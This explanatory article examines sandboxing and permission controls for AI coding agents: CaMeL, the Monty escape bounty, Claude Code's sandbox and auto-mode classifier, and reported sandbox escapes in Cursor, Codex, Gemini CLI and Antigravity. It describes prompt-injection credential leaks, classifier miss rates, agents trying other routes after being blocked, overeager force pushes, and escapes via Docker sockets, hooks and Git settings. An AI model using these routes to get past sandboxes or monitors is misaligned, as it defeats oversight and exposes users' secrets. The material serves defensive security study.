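CaMeL's interpreter records the sources of every value. The record for `address` shows that it came from the return form. If the program joins the address to other text, the result inherits the sources of both parts. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The shop's policy might allow receipts to go only to addresses from the customer database, in which case the interpreter refuses this call, even if the address looks normal.

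CaMeL's design doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using it in companies, says it treats the model as a black box. The paper also contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that controls only system permissions. If such a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks therefore add to a sandbox instead of replacing it.

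Sources can matter even when no value passes from one place to another:

```python
if "damaged" in form.reason:
    issue_refund(r.customer, 20.00)
```

Neither argument comes from the form, but whether the shop pays depends on the form. To catch this, an interpreter has to track what data each decision depends on, as well as where values come from. This is hard in Python because any line might raise an error and send the program down a different path. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that such errors, along with Python's loose typing and its ability to inspect itself, prevent strong guarantees. It proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

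CaMeL's protection also makes the agent somewhat less useful. One model writes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so the agent struggles with requests such as "do whatever this supplier's email asks", where the email determines the steps. Someone must also write the policies. The shop's rule cannot distinguish a customer who has really changed email address from an attacker, so the shop must either refuse both or ask a person.

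### The escape of May 2026

Monty is designed to give programs no access to files, but this protection depends on the Rust code that implements it. Pydantic tested it by hiding a secret on a public server and offering $5,000 to anyone who could read it with a Monty program. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs read it in less than 48 hours, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026).

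Rust normally checks that a program never uses memory after freeing it. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in passages marked `unsafe`, where they have to guarantee safety themselves. Monty had a few such passages, partly because Python objects refer to one another in ways that Rust's checks handle badly. Rust has safe alternatives, but Pydantic had rejected them as slower and more complicated.

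The `unsafe` code relied on Monty's *garbage collector*, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, never to free an object still in use. But the collector overlooked some of those objects, which gave attackers a way to run their own code outside the interpreter's control. Hewitt writes that without the `unsafe` code, the collector's mistake would probably have caused a crash or a wrong result instead.

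Pydantic corrected the collector in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the remaining `unsafe` code. Hewitt concedes that the collector's design still didn't rule out another overlooked object. He also calls it a credit to Monty that people found only one such flaw in over a million attempts. The 48 hours are more informative than the number of requests, which is weak evidence of how many skilled people were looking.

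Evidence from a second round, which ran from the end of May until August, is better. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read the secrets, though participants did report crashes and some faults in the resource limits. An unclaimed prize is reasonable evidence that a sandbox has no easily found holes, but an attacker with more to gain than the prize might look harder.

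Monty originally ran inside the developer's own process, so an escape gave an attacker access to everything in that process. Pydantic's Python version now always runs it in a separate worker process, which starts with none of the host's environment variables. The host treats every message from a worker as possibly hostile, which smolagents failed to do when it unpickled results from its remote sandboxes.

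A separate process is a modest boundary, however. A local worker has no container or virtual machine around it, so an attacker who escapes is still on the machine that runs the agent. With a remote worker, the attacker would be on a different machine. Each worker can serve up to 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so a compromised one could spy on later users. Pydantic advises replacing the worker after every session when users don't trust each other.

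### Does an agent need a full sandbox?

Pydantic argues that most developers could do without a container or virtual machine. Its case is strongest for an agent that already works through tool calls. The shop's agent has `list_returns` and `issue_refund` as tools, so letting a Monty program call the same two functions gives the model loops and arithmetic but no new access to the outside world. To provide the same loops with a full Python installation, the shop would have to start with a system that can do almost anything, then find and block all the access it doesn't want to allow. The controls for this differ between operating systems, and the shop could get any setting wrong. It could instead pay an outside company to run the code, but its security team would have to approve that.

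Monty is also quick to start. Pydantic published these measurements of its own product and the alternatives:

| Approach | Start-up time measured by Pydantic |
|---|---|
| Monty, inside the host process | 0.004 ms |
| Docker, which runs containers | 195 ms |
| Commercial sandbox services | about 1,000 ms or more |
| Pyodide, which is Python compiled to WebAssembly | 2,800 ms |

The first figure is for a way of running Monty that the Python version no longer offers. It also excludes type checking, which raised the time to 4.8 ms. Pydantic's *Crate monty* now advises against running untrusted code inside the host process, because a crash in the interpreter would crash the host too. For the current design, Pydantic reports 1.2 ms to start a sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 1,900 ms for a sandbox service.

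How much startup time matters depends on the work. In Pydantic's own test, an agent took 9.1 seconds to compare the weather in two cities with one program and 12.2 seconds with separate tool calls. The model and the tools took up almost all of that time, and starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to the faster run. A company that runs thousands of short programs an hour has more to gain from faster startup than one person waiting for an answer.

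Cloudflare's Code Mode has the same basic design as Monty and also pauses at host calls for approval. The main difference is that models write JavaScript, which Cloudflare runs on an existing engine instead of a new interpreter.

Pyodide creates the same kind of boundary with *WebAssembly*, a compact format for compiled programs that web browsers can run. A WebAssembly program gets its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that its host provides. Pyodide runs the whole standard Python interpreter in WebAssembly, so it supports far more existing code than Monty does, including packages such as `pandas`. But Pyodide was built for web pages and lets Python code call the JavaScript around it, so a developer who wants a sandbox has to restrict that JavaScript as well.

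Monty can also run inside WebAssembly. Willison (2026) did this using Pyodide in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. An attacker who exploited a memory error in Monty would then still be confined to WebAssembly. Willison's *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* instead uses MicroPython, a small version of Python, compiled to WebAssembly, to run plugins without letting them read private files or use the network. He released it as an early test version.

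Monty's main drawback is that it supports only part of Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists third-party packages as unsupported, so an agent can't use `pandas` or `numpy`. Monty also lacks functions that use `yield` to produce values one at a time, the `del` statement, and common standard modules such as `enum` and `string`. Willison doesn't consider this much of a problem, because models are good at rewriting code after an error. That works for a missing statement, but rewriting a statistics package in basic Python is rarely practical. The developer then has to supply the package's abilities as host functions, each of which needs its own checks.

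Monty is also young. In August 2026, its documentation still called it experimental and "not ready for prime time". Version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) released on November 24, is labeled "Production/Stable". The change reflects real work on the interpreter, but Monty has been in use for less than one year, compared with more than three decades for CPython.

These limits hardly matter for the refund agent, which needs only a loop, a comparison and two functions. But a coding agent must install packages, edit a project's files and run whatever tests the project contains, and no short list of host functions can cover that.

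## Claude Code: from approval prompts to an operating-system sandbox

For this kind of open-ended work, Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model a *shell*, the program that runs typed commands, on the developer's computer. Unless restricted, the model's commands have all the ambient authority of the developer's account.

Anthropic first relied on the developer to approve each command. Later it added a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and then a second model that approves or blocks actions in the developer's place.

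### Asking before each action

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for commands Claude Code could recognize as safe, such as `echo`, which prints text. Anthropic thought these prompts were workable because the typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and judge their risk.

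Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. They paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and they approved about 93% of prompts overall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 93 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 93%, and so will someone who refuses seven in every 100 at random. Telling the two apart requires testing them on commands known to be dangerous.

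Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the 13.6% may understate how carefully people review commands on their own machines. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, because they stayed the same throughout. Anthropic used the results to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

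Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect a preference for a different design rather than a concern about safety. Still, people seem to engage more with a proposal than with a stream of single commands.

Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. According to the news site The Decoder, new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of their sessions. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong, which may take at least as much attention as clicking through prompts. But the user has to notice the problem, and even then an interruption can come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. Anthropic expects problems to become harder to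 notice as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code terminal users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as `python`, which can run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.

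### The operating-system sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands. The developer sets a boundary once, and commands can then run inside it without approval. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

The sandbox uses existing operating-system tools. On macOS it uses *Seatbelt*, a built-in framework that checks a process's file and network operations against a set of rules. On Linux it uses *bubblewrap*, a program that starts a command in new *namespaces*, each of which gives a process its own view of one part of the system, such as the disk or the network. The kernel enforces the rules for both tools, so they apply regardless of the model's intent or the command's name.

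By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer but can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can't contact an outside server until someone approves that server's name. Anthropic's sandbox documentation also lists files inside the project folder that stay protected, including Claude Code's own settings.

### One command and its child processes

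Suppose a developer at the shop asks Claude Code to fix the refund program and run its tests. The model requests the command `npm test`. Someone approving it would see only those two words, not the code in the test files. If the developer has turned on the sandbox and chosen its *auto-allow* setting, Claude Code starts the command without asking:

```
Claude Code (the developer's full access)
├── proxy (checks the name of each server)
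└── sandbox
    └── npm test
        └── node
            └── test runner
                └── refund tests
```

On Linux, bubblewrap sets up the restricted view of the disk and network before `npm` starts. `npm` then starts Node, which runs JavaScript, and Node starts the test runner. Each child process inherits its parent's restrictions, so they apply to every program the tests start, whatever it is called.

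One test successfully saves a report in the project folder. Another tries to add a line to the shell's startup file, which is in the developer's home folder and runs each time a shell opens. The kernel blocks the write and returns an error, such as "Read-only file system" on Linux, even if nobody recognizes that the line is dangerous.

A third test downloads sample data. The sandbox has no direct network connection, but it can reach a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets variables that direct ordinary download tools to this proxy. The proxy checks the server's name against a list of allowed names, which starts empty. If the name isn't on the list, the test waits while Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it.

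Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore those variables and try to connect directly. Their connections fail even if the server is on the list. On macOS, Seatbelt has the same effect by blocking all connections except the one to the proxy.

When the command finishes, the model receives its output, including the names of any blocked servers. It can then change the test or ask to run the command again outside the sandbox.

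### Why file and network limits need each other

Commands can read most of the disk, and the sandbox has no built-in list of password files to hide, so it relies on the network limit to keep private files from leaving the computer. Without that limit, a malicious test could read the developer's *SSH keys*, the files used to log in to other machines, and send them to an attacker.

Limiting where a command can write also helps enforce the network limit. A command that could write anywhere could put instructions in a shell startup file or in Claude Code's settings, and those instructions would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to the settings files, even though they are in a folder where the agent can otherwise write.

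An exception to one limit can therefore weaken the other. For example, developers can let sandboxed commands use a *Unix socket*, a channel between programs on the same machine. If they allow the socket that controls Docker, a sandboxed command can use Docker to take over the host.

The network limit is also fairly coarse. The proxy checks the server name a program supplies but by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to reach a different server by disguising the request. Even a connection that does go to an approved server can carry private data out, as happened with Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

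Developers can reduce the risk by hiding particular password files from sandboxed commands. They can also *mask* a password, so the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to servers the developer chooses. A malicious test could then use the password with those servers but couldn't copy it. Masking requires the developer to let the proxy decrypt the traffic.

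### What the sandbox leaves out

Anthropic ships the sandbox turned off, although a company can require it for all its developers. It works on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, but not on Windows itself. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, but a setting makes it refuse to start instead.

Even when it is on, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so hiding a password file from sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it.

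*Hooks*, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. So do local *MCP servers*, programs that give the agent extra tools. Some hooks from project files ran before the user had agreed to trust the project.

Some legitimate commands don't work inside the sandbox, so Claude Code is designed to let Claude ask to rerun a failed command outside it. In Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most actions, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But a rule that already approves the command also approves the unsandboxed retry, with no prompt. For example, a rule written to avoid prompts for a download tool can let that tool run outside the sandbox. Developers can turn these retries off.

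Anthropic's isolation guide says the shell sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the same sandbox, so that the file tools, hooks and MCP servers have the same limits. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code runs in a virtual machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* quotes Willison, who had early access, describing the cloud version as effectively Claude Code running in Anthropic's container with permission checks turned off.

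### Auto mode: a model as the approver

In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model, the *classifier*, reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks, for people who want to start a long task and walk away.

It is now one of six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares:

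| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier and other safety checks |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; the rest fail |
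| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. A new user therefore gets the classifier by default but not the sandbox.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except broad ones such as a rule that approves every `python` command. It then allows most reads and most edits inside the project. The classifier checks much of what remains, including shell commands that change something and requests to outside services.

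Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps instructions hidden in a web page or file from influencing it directly. Without the results, however, the classifier may be unable to tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier can't check whether a tool returned that number or the agent guessed it.

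It first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower one that reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. The slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

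Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" behavior comes from that 17%. The test set had only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine misses, and the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

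In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated the request as permission for a *force push*, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic's current rules require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the force push would overwrite.

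The classifier also has the same problem as any scanner that reads a program before it runs. For example, a command might delete everything in `$VAR`, a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. Anthropic's rules block such a command until Claude writes out the actual path. In Code Mode, where Claude writes a program that calls several tools, the classifier reviews the program once but not the individual calls. With the shop's refund loop, it would not review the actual payments.

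In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The 89% may be higher than the 83% for the 52 real cases because the study's commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous and consent was easier to judge. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also attacked the classifier over two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

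Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of work they were doing.

### Five risky actions

An 83% catch rate sounds less reassuring over a long task. Suppose the agent attempts five risky actions, and the classifier has an independent 83% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all five is 0.83 multiplied by itself five times, or about 39%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore:

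1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61, or 61%

This figure is also uncertain because the test set is small. It would be 38% with a miss rate of 9% and 83% with a miss rate of 30%.

The five decisions probably aren't independent, because they share a conversation. If the classifier wrongly treats a message as permission for one force push, it may make the same mistake the next time. Misses would then be concentrated in certain sessions. Suppose the classifier catches every risky action in half of all sessions and 66% of them in the other half. The average is still 83%, but the chance of at least one miss in five falls to 44% overall and is 87% in the worse half.

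The agent's response to a block can instead raise the risk. Claude receives the reason for the block and usually tries another way to finish the job. That alternative may be safer, but it may also be an equally harmful action that the classifier misses. To limit this risk, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The calculation covers only risky actions, and most tasks may contain none. It also doesn't measure how much damage a missed one would do. A mistaken deletion inside the project folder might be easy to undo, while one on a shared server might not be. A sandbox can limit which of these deletions an agent's commands can cause.

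### The prompt that an employee pasted

In an internal exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's cloud passwords in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise began with an email that looked like an ordinary request for help.

Human approval offered little protection because Claude Code asks the person at the keyboard, whom the attacker had already convinced to run the prompt. An employee who trusts a colleague's instructions has little reason to question the commands that carry them out. An alert employee could still have spotted the password file in a command, but approval fatigue makes people less alert.

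The model's defenses failed too, because they relied on the assumption that users want what they type. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

The sandbox's default settings would have solved only part of this problem. They let commands read the password file but stop connections to unknown servers. In Manual mode, they then prompt the user about the connection, and that user would have been the same employee. A stronger setup hides the password file and refuses unknown servers without a prompt, so nobody can be persuaded to make an exception.

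Anthropic has since also changed the classifier so that sending secrets to an outside destination is one of the actions it is supposed to block even if the user asks for it. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This removes the assumption that a user's request makes the action safe, but the classifier still has to recognize the action. In an earlier test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

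After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### How other coding agents grant permission

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, studied the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. He left out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code. He found no standard approach to permissions among agents that people use interactively:

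| Agent | Limit on running code | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux | A second model scores the risk of each tool call |
| Google's Gemini CLI | None | Configurable rules allow an action, block it or ask the user |
| OpenCode | None | The user can allow an action once, always allow it or reject it |
| Cline | None, but it saves the project's state after each action | Settings for each kind of action, up to full autonomy |
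| Aider | None | The user chooses the files and reviews the changes |

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. Five other agents in the study, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, run their commands in Docker containers. Researchers built most of these agents to fix software bugs automatically on benchmarks, where there may be nobody to approve anything.

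Cline's saved states let a user undo a bad edit to the project, but they can't take back a password that has left the machine. Gemini CLI and OpenCode depend on rules or on the user's answers, so a broad rule or a tired user can remove most of their protection. Aider requires more of the user from the start, but it also gives the model less freedom, because the model can't search the project or choose commands by itself.

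Codex CLI is the closest to Claude Code. A second model scores each tool call's risk from 0 to 100, and Codex blocks calls that score above 80. The main model can also ask for wider sandbox access during a session. Rombaut found no other agent among the 13 that used one model to judge the safety of another's actions. The coding tool Cursor has since introduced Auto-review, and Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it as Anthropic does for auto mode, which is that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

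Anthropic commissioned the research company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. With Codex's reviewing model turned on, 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the model itself. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterward, which may have changed the comparison.

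## Coding agents: project files that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox limits `npm test` and every process it starts. The sandbox doesn't limit the code editor, Git (which records a project's versions) or Docker, because the developer started those separately, with full access to the computer. These programs read files in the *workspace*, the folder where the agent is allowed to work, and some of them run commands they find there. So an agent that can't run a program outside its sandbox may still be able to write a file that causes the editor to run it.

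Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to add a reporting package to the refund program. The package's README, the introductory text that comes with most software projects, contains a prompt injection. The agent follows it and writes a settings file in the workspace. The sandbox allows this, since writing project files is the agent's job. Later the editor reads the file:

```
agent (limited by the sandbox)
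└── writes a settings file in the workspace

code editor (the developer's full access)
└── reads the settings file
    └── starts the program named in it (full access)
```

The new program inherits the editor's access, so it can do anything the developer can.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), a review for the security company Pillar, separates what an agent can run, what it can write, and what the host later does with those writes. A sandbox such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap can control what the agent runs and writes, but what the host does depends on every other program that reads the workspace. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, but its makers can't know the settings of every editor extension a developer might install.

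### Seven findings in four products

Pillar's researchers tested Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a code editor built around agents. In almost every case, a trusted program outside the sandbox did the damage, so the agent didn't have to break out.

Cohen and colleagues sort the failures into four classes. Denylists have gaps, because an operating system offers more ways to act than anyone can list. Workspace settings can act as code when a trusted program runs the commands they contain. A command that looks safe by name can become dangerous through its arguments or configuration. A privileged service on the same machine, if the agent can reach it, can carry out actions for the agent that the sandbox forbids.

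| Assumption that failed | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A denylist covered every dangerous operation | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity and didn't patch it |
| The editor's task settings were harmless data | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity and didn't patch it |
| Hook settings in another product's format were harmless data | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The project's own copy of Python was safe to run | Cursor | Fixed |
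| Git's settings were always in a folder with the usual name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| A Git command for displaying changes couldn't write files | Codex CLI | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Limits on the agent also limited what Docker did for it | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google didn't treat it as a vulnerability |

Pillar sells endpoint security software, which monitors people's computers. Its product watches for host programs that run files an agent wrote, so the company has a commercial reason to argue that sandboxes aren't enough. But other researchers have found similar problems. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate described much the same pattern earlier in 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands*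 (2026) covers two more Cursor escapes found by Cato AI Labs, both with severity scores of 9.8 out of 10.

More independent evidence comes from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that added a category for coding agents in May 2026. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded modes that skip permission checks, as well as attacks that only persuaded the model to say something. Some entries repeated flaws the vendors already knew about.

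All of this shows that escapes were possible in ordinary use. It says little about how often criminals have tried them.

### How the vendors responded

Cursor fixed all four flaws that affected it. In the hook case, Cursor had accepted settings in Claude Code's format so that teams could use both products, and it ran the hooks without asking for approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* lists every version before 3.0.0 as affected. Cursor released 3.0 on April 2, so users who updated promptly had the fix more than three months before Pillar published its findings.

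Fogel (2026) says in *GitPwned* that Pillar reported the Git flaw on January 7. OpenAI took four weeks to fix it. Codex treated a built-in list of commands as harmless whatever their arguments. It ran them without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox, so a single command wrongly included on the list bypassed both protections.

Bugcrowd, the company that screened the report, couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the command. He is right that a design shouldn't depend on refusals, though the Trajectory Labs tests of Claude and Codex suggest that refusals do make successful attacks rarer.

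*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes three different responses to nearly the same report of the Docker escape, which worked only if the machine had Docker Desktop and the agent had network access. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* records a Cursor flaw of this kind that ended with version 3.0.0. OpenAI agreed the behavior was unintended but said it depended on the user's configuration, because Codex's current permission system blocks such connections unless the user has allowed them. It paid for the report, labeled it informational and declined to request a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

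Pillar's own overview marks this finding as fixed, but Lisichkin's account supports that only for Cursor.

Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick a developer, or get one to trust a *repository* (a project's files and their history) that contains an injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google didn't patch either flaw, and Pillar responds that developers trust unfamiliar repositories all the time.

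Google is right that an attack is less likely to work if the victim has to cooperate, but an attacker who plants an injection in a popular package doesn't need any particular developer to fall for it. Google did act on an earlier Antigravity flaw that Pillar reported, which CyberScoop describes as getting past the product's secure mode. Google fixed it in less than eight weeks and paid a bounty.

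### Before the user trusts the folder

Before it starts work in a folder, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts that folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had answered.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings define a hook. Claude Code used to read project settings during startup, so the hook ran before the trust question appeared. Its designers had treated loading settings as a harmless part of startup. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from the folder too early.

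Anthropic fixed each problem by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before it parses or runs anything from the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting localhost connections like requests from the internet.

Rashidi checked two public records of such flaws in Claude Code. One flaw, rated 8.8 for severity, affected versions before 1.0.111 and let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt. The other, rated 7.5, could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed anything. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

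Codex has had similar vulnerabilities. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes a project file that could redirect Codex to settings inside the project, which Codex then trusted. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, 13 days after the report. A Pwn2Own team later found a different flaw in how Codex handled the arguments of Git commands. To be attacked this way, the victim had to open a malicious folder, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). OpenAI has fixed that flaw too.

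Even when the prompt comes first, the developer may not be ready to answer it. Someone who downloads a stranger's code to review it hasn't read it yet, and may want the agent's help reading it. The answer also reflects only what the folder contains at that moment. In most of Pillar's cases, the workspace could have been harmless when the developer accepted it, because the agent added the dangerous file afterward.

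### Between the check and the action

Security researchers call this kind of gap *time of check to time of use*. A program checks that something is safe but acts on it later, when it may have changed. In a survey of 39 papers on how agents run code, Rashidi counts this gap among four root causes behind much of that research, with systems checking a permission once and then trusting it indefinitely.

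For example, the shop's developer might read the test files at ten o'clock and approve `npm test` for the rest of the day. If the agent edits the tests at eleven, the same approved command will run code that nobody has read.

File paths have the same problem. A *symbolic link* is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else, so a path that appears to be inside the workspace can lead outside it. Anthropic's rule for its Cowork product is to follow the link and then check where it ends. Another process could still replace the link just after the check. To guard against this, a program can open the file once, check what it has opened, and use that open file instead of looking up the path again.

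Pillar's findings show a wider version of the problem, in which the file doesn't have to change. The sandbox checks whether the agent may write in a folder, and the editor later runs a command from a file there. Nothing checks whether the agent may cause that command to run with the developer's full access. A better check on the write wouldn't necessarily help, because one program can treat a file as plain data while another runs it as a command. The host needs its own check when it uses the file.

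A safety check can itself let code run outside the sandbox. Aikido lists a flaw in Codex versions before 0.136.0 in which the code that judged whether a command was safe could run a program from the repository before the sandbox applied.

The usual remedy is to check again immediately before acting. This is difficult for an agent because the model often bases a decision on something it read several steps earlier. Rashidi cites a 66-task study that combined rewriting the prompt, watching for changes, and merging separate tools so that less could happen between them. The share of runs with such a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three runs if each task counts as one run, so the result is encouraging but weak. Developers can do better when they control the function that acts. For example, a refund function that looks up the current record and pays in a single operation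 leaves no time for the record to change.

### Defenses and their costs

Pillar recommends that sandboxes deny everything by default and then permit what the agent needs. Evidence about denylists supports this. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to look for ways around lists of forbidden shell commands and tests those bypasses in a sandbox. Of the 1,709 lists it examined from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Antigravity's denylist covered operating-system features instead of shell commands, but it also required its author to anticipate everything that should be blocked.

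Denying by default stops legitimate tools from working until someone works out what access they need. It also isn't sufficient, since Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all used profiles that denied by default and Lisichkin still escaped the sandbox through Docker. A vendor can also block the connection to Docker, but many projects use Docker to run a test database, and an agent without it can't run tests that need the database. Lisichkin's longer-term suggestions include stronger isolation for the agent, in a real container or behind a layer that handles its requests to the kernel.

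#### Protecting settings files

A sandbox can also block the agent from writing settings that other programs will run, but it is hard to know which files those are. Cursor 2.5 had already fixed one escape through Git's settings, according to Intruder. Pillar then found that Git can keep its settings in a folder with a different name, which Cursor's rules didn't cover. The hook flaw was similar because the dangerous file was in another product's format.

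Sometimes the agent has a good reason to change these files, for instance when a developer asks it to set up a new project. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) proposes a separate approval prompt that names the command and the file it came from. This gives the developer something specific to judge, but the extra prompts add to approval fatigue.

The program that acts on the file may also be the agent itself. Many agents load saved notes or instructions at the start of each session, and Anthropic warns that an injection in one of those files is loaded again each time. Blocking all writes to these files would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer save notes for later sessions.

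#### Judging the whole command

Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) explains that Codex now inspects a Git command's arguments and any settings the command overrides, as well as its name, and requires approval unless the command only reads. This takes continuing work, because someone has to know what every option does. Fogel points out that Git has a great many options, and that download and archiving tools have the same problem.

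The repair also covered only part of what a command depends on. Backslash Security describes a later flaw in which Codex's feature for displaying changes ran helper programs specified in the repository. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.136.0. Codex is not unusual. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat conference presentation, lists ten command-injection flaws across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. In one, Gemini CLI's checker looked for commands in PowerShell, a shell language common on Windows, but didn't recognize some of the ways PowerShell can start programs.

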